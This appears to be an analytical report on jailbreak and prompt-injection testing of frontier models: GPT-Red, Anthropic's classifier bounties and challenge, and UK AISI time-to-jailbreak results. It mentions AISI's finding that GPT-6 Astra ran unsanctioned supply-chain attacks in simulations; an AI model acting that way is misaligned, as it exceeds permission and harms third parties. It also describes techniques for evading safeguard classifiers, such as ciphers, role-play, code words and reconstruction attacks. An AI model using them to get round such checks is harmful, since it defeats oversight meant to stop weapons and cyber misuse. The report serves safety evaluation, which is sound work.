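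OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In the rebuilt competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success if they were independent. GPT-Red also helped to train the model it was testing. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on particularly strong attacks and on types of task they had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original competition, although this was a static test.

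### Why the evidence is mainly about prompt injection

OpenAI uses "direct prompt injection" to mean a user's attempt to override the system prompt, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a PIN. The shop's customer who wants a forbidden discount is attempting something similar, so these results are relevant to rules like the shop's discount rule. However, GPT-Red's final attack in these tests was limited to one message, while the customer needed several.

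The results provide much less evidence about jailbreaks that seek dangerous help. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on these jailbreaks and on attacks over several messages. One likely reason is that software can easily check whether an agent leaked a file or revealed a PIN. For jailbreaks, the training relied on detailed scoring guides to rate how harmful an answer was, which leaves more room for mistakes.

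OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a separate jailbreak test in which attackers adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. The test excludes the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive. Even so, there is no sign that the large improvement on prompt injection carried over to jailbreaks. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, as described in the section on the UK AI Security Institute.

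Outsiders can't easily check the GPT-Red results because OpenAI keeps the model internal so that criminals can't use it. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers the model too dangerous to share. OpenAI also built both the attacker and the defender and ran the tests itself.

### What each method covers and misses

A developer can combine these methods, using each for the work it does most efficiently. Human testers look for new kinds of jailbreak, an automated attacker tries variations on them, and the developer adds the successful prompts to a fixed test suite for the next release. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favours combining methods, because manual red-teaming takes skilled staff, planning and a lot of time.

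| Method | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static suite | Known attacks on many topics | Very low | High, with the same prompts each time | New techniques and routes that open up in conversation |
| Expert testers | A limited number of goals, in depth | High, mostly in working hours | Low, because testers differ and learn | Rare failures that take hundreds of tries, and harms outside their expertise |
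| A person with a script | Many variations on one idea | Moderate | High for the script, low for the idea | Harms that software can't recognise |
| Prompts from a model without feedback | Many topics and wordings | Low | Moderate, since each batch differs | Anything that depends on reading the reply |
| Rewriting and tree search | One goal at a time, in natural language | Up to dozens of rounds per goal | Moderate, since results vary between runs | Routes that need several messages, and successes that the judge misreads |
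| Conversational and reasoning-model attackers | Routes through several messages | Moderate, rising with the length of the conversation | Moderate, until the attacking model changes | Goals that the attacking model refuses to pursue |
| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Many variations on the kinds of task in training | Very high to train, then much lower per attack | High for the owner, none for outsiders if the model is private | Types of attack that were rare or absent in training |

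## Anthropic's classifier trials of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has developed classifiers that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. It has tested this safeguard with invited testers, a static test suite and a public contest, so we can compare what each method found. Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public, somebody found one within a week.

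### From written rules to classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to stop a chatbot from helping people with no scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such people need help with many steps and can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would get the chatbot to answer nearly every question along the way in detail.

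The system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. The example for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. It forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals, or produce more of them. The researchers included permitted topics so that the classifiers would learn not to block everything about chemistry.

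A language model without safety training then writes questions on all these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the examples and puts some into the form of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Finally, the researchers add ordinary requests from contractors. They can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

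The researchers used these examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt and is also trained to block attempts to set up a secret code with the chatbot. The output classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

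### The bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It worked with HackerOne, which specialises in bug bounties, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues count 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

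The researchers estimated working time from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" corresponds to the low end of that range.

Each answer was scored against a guide to the key facts, and it counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

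The most successful testers mainly exploited the scoring guide. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which scored points by being long. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers excluded it from their results. That makes sense for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

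The researchers replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts to see how much each safeguard contributed. The prompts worked about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on ordinary Claude. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions so much.

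The prototype was far too strict to release. It refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues then trained new classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They used a smaller model to save money, greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. To test the classifiers, they wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and combined them with known jailbreaks, ciphers, translations and other changes. They discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training.

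They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the number of test prompts as 10,000, which may refer to the whole collection.

Without classifiers, 86% of attempts succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions. But the test suite was static, and the researchers had used their jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds, so the result may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work.

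The new classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. These classifiers guarded only against chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the full range of CBRN topics from the bounty, and that version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

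### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one forbidden question, and an automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. (Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so more may have tried.)

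VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* mentions an early bug in the contest's interface that let people reach higher levels without a jailbreak. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a complaint that Anthropic was getting the community to work for nothing. On 5 February, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

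A participant first passed the last level on the sixth day. According to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic's Jan Leike announced this on 9 February and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end of the contest, four participants had passed all eight levels, and one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic called another winner's jailbreak borderline because it needed changes for some questions and the winner had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

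The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak of such a system was possible, which neither earlier test had done. The approaches that worked best were ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, role-play, prompt injection, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The automated test had included ciphers too, but none of its techniques got answers to every question. Participants in the challenge, who could see the grader's verdicts and change their approach, found one that did.

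The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

### Why the three results are compatible

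| | Bug bounty | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Strict prototype covering all CBRN topics | Revised classifiers for chemical weapons | Classifiers for chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Stored prompts | 339 participants |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | 5,681 held-out attempts | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers passed | None | Automated grader |
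| Success | Ten questions, at least half the detail of an unguarded model | A single answer covering at least a quarter of the expected topics | Eight questions, with enough detail to satisfy the grader |
| Top reward | $15,000 | None | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR per attempt of 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

The most important difference is probably how strict each system was. The prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so even a well-disguised request had a good chance of being blocked. People in the public challenge also got much more help from the grader than people in the bounty got from their single retry.

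The automated test measured how often individual attempts succeeded. Roughly 250 of the 5,681 attempts (4.4%) did, so forbidden answers were available even though no technique obtained them all. An answer also needed less detail to count as a success than in the bounty.

Luck could explain why only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. The number of hours can't, since people probably spent more of them on the bounty. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%, so these results would not be surprising even if the two systems had been equally robust.

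### Constitutional Classifiers++

In May 2025, Anthropic started another invitation-only bug bounty to test updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers later moved on to Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starting with an older design that still had separate input and output classifiers. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in the older design. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, so the winning jailbreak in the public challenge wasn't a fluke.

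Many of the attacks relied on each classifier seeing only one side of the conversation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocent material and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words or riddles, which may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

Such tricks can also make the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The large difference suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

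Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the older design, so they then put a cheap classifier in front to check every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

In the final system, a linear probe does the initial check. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activations into a score for how harmful the exchange seems. The model computes these activations anyway when it writes an answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

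final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' prompts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of real queries refused | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
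| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0 in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four because its rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 prompts was the lowest.

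A single vulnerability is very little evidence for this ranking. At the older design's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 prompts. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, and about 48% of the time at the two-stage system's rate. The final system may well be more robust than the older design, but these figures can't show that it is more robust than the two-stage system.

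The number of vulnerabilities found per prompt also depends on how testers work. They sent about 114 prompts per hour, so some were probably using scripts. A script that sends thousands of near-copies lowers the rate without making the system safer. But testers of the two-stage and final systems got sample questions with scoring guides and could earn up to $35,000, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find.

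Bounty participants sent the two-stage system 569,000 prompts without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak can therefore be misleading. The next section covers government testers' results on later systems.

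### Robustness, false positives and cost

The clearest improvement is in compute use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the final system would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of early 2025.

According to the same post, refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final system flagged during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the older design on real traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems immediately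 before it.

The 0.05% isn't strictly a false-positive rate either, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. If they were all harmless, a service with ten million queries a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 a day. Scientists would probably notice the refusals most, since the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic lets some organisations use models without these restrictions after checking who they are and how they protect their data.

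A developer can nearly always make a system look more robust by making it refuse more, as the prototype with a 44% refusal rate shows. To make the comparison fairer, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Testers then found fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per prompt in the exchange classifier. This gain didn't come from refusing more, so it is better evidence of progress than a lower attack success rate alone.

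### Do the bounty rules narrow the attack?

When Anthropic announced the classifiers, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the company had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a jailbreak answering only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their best tester. In the model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

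This is a reasonable argument about a complete beginner, but the steps aren't really independent, because a technique that works on one question often works on others. An attacker with some training may also need help with only one or two steps. The public challenge supports Willison's objection even more strongly. Two winners got detailed answers to all eight questions with several jailbreaks, so they had everything a universal jailbreak would have given them.

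However, Anthropic also paid for partial success, based on the number of questions answered. Both papers report attacks that didn't get answers to every question.

The number of universal jailbreaks also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field, but when they say that nobody found one in the final system, they mean that no attack got answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six, so it could count as universal under their definition. The distinction came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the US government's action against its newest models as narrow and non-universal (Willison, 2026).

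The bounties also cover few subjects. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), are limited to universal jailbreaks that reveal harmful biological information. Finding none would not show whether a model resists jailbreaks for malware or fraud. Even within a subject, results depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the first bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

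### Can a developer grade its own system?

Anthropic chose the questions, built the graders and decided which jailbreaks were universal. Under the current rules, it awards bounties at its sole discretion, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without permission, they may not publish their jailbreaks, the questions or details of the classifiers. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but a tester who thinks Anthropic wrongly rejected a report can't show it to anyone else.

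The graders have made mistakes in both directions. In the first bounty, testers got high scores for answers that probably weren't very useful. In the public challenge, the grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth level. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the results of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped just short of the last level.

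To Anthropic's credit, we know about most of these problems because it published them. It also reported the programming error in the first bounty and described the system's design to the testers, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The public challenge put its reputation at risk, and it announced the universal jailbreak three days after the contest ended.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, but peer review is only a partial check because reviewers don't normally repeat thousands of hours of red-teaming. Outside testers can do more, and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI access to various versions of the newer system. The paper doesn't report what each of them found.

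## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of successive models, up to GPT-5.6

Anthropic paid for the bounties on its own classifiers and decided which results counted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does not sell chatbots. Its experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that break a company's policies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

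AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the companies can decide what access to give. Much of the public information about individual models comes from system cards, in which companies describe their tests of new models. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results in this section are OpenAI's summaries of AISI's findings.

### What the testers can see

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before release. Its experts reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the experts attacked again. OpenAI gave them "grey box" access, which is more than an ordinary user has but less than full access to the model. They could see the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, how the classifiers labelled each message, and the reasoning of a separate model that decides whether to block an answer.

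An ordinary user whose request fails may not know whether the chatbot refused it or a classifier blocked it. AISI's experts could tell, and they could check whether a new wording came closer to passing, so they should find jailbreaks faster than equally skilled outsiders. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers this kind of information, although it makes the test harder for the developer to pass.

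### Why AISI measures time

AISI reports the time to jailbreak, which is the working time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak with a high success rate. It would learn little from an attack success rate alone, because its experts keep working until they have an attack that succeeds on most requests. In one comparison of two systems, the final attacks performed about equally well, but one had taken about 40 times as long to find. Unlike the calendar time from launch to the first public jailbreak, the time to jailbreak doesn't depend on how many people attack the system.

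Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, calls the time needed to break a system a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One problem is that the testers improve. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. A new system that takes as long to break as an old one did may therefore be more robust.

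Comparing times from different testing programmes is even harder. The four universal jailbreaks that testers found against Anthropic's older classifiers took 27 hours on average, but those testers had different skills, questions and access from AISI's. Times to jailbreak are most informative when the same team tests two systems under the same conditions.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The 40-fold difference is between two leading systems, which AISI doesn't name, released about six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. Both tests were about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

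The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two systems and one subject are too few to support such a broad claim. The times would also vary if AISI repeated the test, since an expert may try the right idea first or last. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for the wait until a chance event, then one measurement per system gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the ratio of the average times. The later system was probably harder to break, but we can't say by how much.

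The two times also measure different work. The ten-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, so the expert only had to find it and apply it. For the later system, the expert had to invent a new attack. If somebody published that attack, others could probably use it within minutes, until the company fixed the problem. Time to jailbreak therefore measures only the first attacker's effort.

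AISI has also compared times across subjects and companies. Davies gives approximate figures for both:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

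Differences between subjects help to explain why public reports conflict. A company can truthfully say that its chatbot strongly resists requests about biological weapons, while users post jailbreaks on other subjects within an hour of its launch. Some of the classifiers look only for particular kinds of misuse. AISI adds that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to protect, because a company can block more requests without annoying many customers. Coverage can be uneven even within one subject, and some systems answered certain forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

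Open-weight models did much worse. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any classifiers that come with it, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Capable models aren't much harder to break

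AISI found that models' general capability was only weakly related to their robustness against attacks. It tested models with attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, and compared the results with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark that companies use to measure general capability. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). When Davies began this work, some people expected that smarter models would understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably.

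Davies notes that the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but he attributes most of the recent progress to companies' work on safeguards, such as classifiers and extra training. The competition data don't measure that work, so they can't confirm his explanation, though they suggest that companies probably can't rely on capability alone to make models robust. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that larger models within a family were no more robust than smaller ones.

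A chatbot's greater capability can even help the attacker, because the user and the chatbot may be able to converse in a code or an obscure language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Unless the company also improves the monitor, its new chatbot may be easier to jailbreak than the old one.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI couldn't check

By 2026, cyber attacks were a more pressing concern because models had become much better at carrying them out. One of AISI's tests of hacking skill simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected one.

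AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using these skills for crime. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

Six hours is much longer than the roughly ten minutes Davies gives for subjects other than biology. OpenAI had added a monitoring system for cyber requests by then, which may explain some of the difference. But the two times are for different models and requests, and Davies doesn't say which subjects his figure covers.

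OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the test. AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and confirmed. That result is encouraging, but it covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

### OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6

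OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 with several layers of safeguards. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. On Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, classifiers also check the model's internal activations while it writes and can pause the answer. OpenAI may restrict or ban the accounts of users who repeatedly seek forbidden help.

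These layers miss some harmful material. OpenAI reports that the combined monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, or about a month of continuous work for 1,000 chips. The search programs used several methods, including reinforcement learning and optimisation.

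OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's skill, unlike many of the jailbreaks Souly and colleagues studied.

With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. Safeguards that miss most individual steps can still stop most attacks on long tasks, because each step is another chance to catch the attacker. If a task takes 200 steps and the safeguards have an independent 1% chance of stopping each one, about 13% of attempts get through all 200.

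OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the success rate of this attack fell to 0%. This was only a static retest of an attack that OpenAI had used to improve the safeguards.

### What the expert testers found

Four private companies began testing the safeguards on 3 June. They used both human experts and automated attacks, and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. Like AISI, they could see the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

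AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch of OpenAI's model, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public benchmarks of hacking skill.

OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the particular jailbreaks AISI reported, which is a weaker claim than saying the fixes worked. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the problem was probably broader than those attacks. Fixes for particular attacks may also fail against small variations, as OpenAI's 2023 update did against typos.

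An automated search that used 700,000 hours of computing still left universal jailbreaks that experts could find in hours. We can't tell which method produced the stronger attack, because OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks. But a developer who relied only on the automated search would have seen the search's best attack fall from 10.0% to 0%, and might have concluded that the work was finished.

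It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls its safeguards for GPT-5.6 its most robust yet, but the reported time to jailbreak it, "within hours", could be more or less than the six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5. AISI's experts had more practice when they tested GPT-5.6 and may have had better access.

### A test scored by its worst result

OpenAI's own multi-turn jailbreak test has a stricter scoring rule than most benchmarks. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts, however many are allowed. The attackers follow strategies that OpenAI's red-teamers developed. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as GPT-5.5.

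If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the model's expected score falls from 98% for one attempt to 36% for 50. OpenAI publishes the scores as a curve, much as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

A strict rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of responses, a model that never gives unsafe help would score only about 61% with a budget of 50 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to be reliable at high budgets, and it expects scores to vary more there. A small difference between two models at high budgets therefore means little.

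### Replacing the saturated content tests

OpenAI has also replaced its saturated tests of whether models produce forbidden content with Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly and runs the tests without the outer safeguards. GPT-5.6 did about as well as earlier reasoning models, except on gore.

This makes the tests informative again, but it also affects comparisons between models. If a developer selects conversations because an old model failed them, the old model will score low on them. A new model that makes just as many mistakes, but in different conversations, will look like an improvement. OpenAI also points out that the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

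To estimate that, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply. Software labelled the new replies, and OpenAI used the labels to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. The method should work well for ordinary conversations but less well for jailbreaks, because users who attacked GPT-5.5 adapted their messages to its replies and would have written different messages to GPT-5.6.

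### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports large gains for GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a static jailbreak test as well as the adaptive one. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused in the static test, again without the outer safeguards.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
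| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cited the cyber figures, 59% and 91.5%, as evidence of stronger safeguards. But attacking models such as GPT-Red had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but the older models were still at a disadvantage.

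The adaptive test is better evidence than the static one. OpenAI says that Astra did better than earlier models on it too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

OpenAI's testers still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added further safeguards. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing time, but that excludes the attacking models' computing, so it can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. The four private companies that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which include how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken.

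Astra's safeguards also block more legitimate work in biology. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested one configuration of Astra and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

In September 2026, AISI separately reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The finding is about what the model does without permission, so it isn't evidence of how easily a user can jailbreak it.

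### Releasing a system that testers can break

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find one, although they had help that a criminal wouldn't have. The case for release therefore depends heavily on what an attacker can do with a jailbreak.

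OpenAI argues that severe harm requires many successful steps, and that its safeguards can stop an attacker at any of them. It says that if each step needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially with the number of steps. This holds only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and each try at a step works half the time. An attacker who must start again after every failure has about a one in a million chance of succeeding in any one run, while one who can retry each step needs only about 40 tries in total. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on account bans and similar controls that force attackers to start over.

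A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further, because one technique may work at every step. OpenAI says it focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for this reason, but AISI found them in every round, including some that worked for long tasks.

OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so releasing it widely could help defenders repair their systems before attackers get better tools. However, GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, up from two for GPT-5.5. AISI judged it capable of attacking at least small companies' poorly secured networks, once it was given access and told to attack. These companies are probably also among the least likely to use a new model to look for flaws.

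AISI makes a more general case for imperfect safeguards. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so criminals will eventually get that ability without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give everyone else time to prepare. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". In late 2025, it estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, which suggests that the buffer may be fairly short. Anyone who can find or buy a working jailbreak gets access even sooner.

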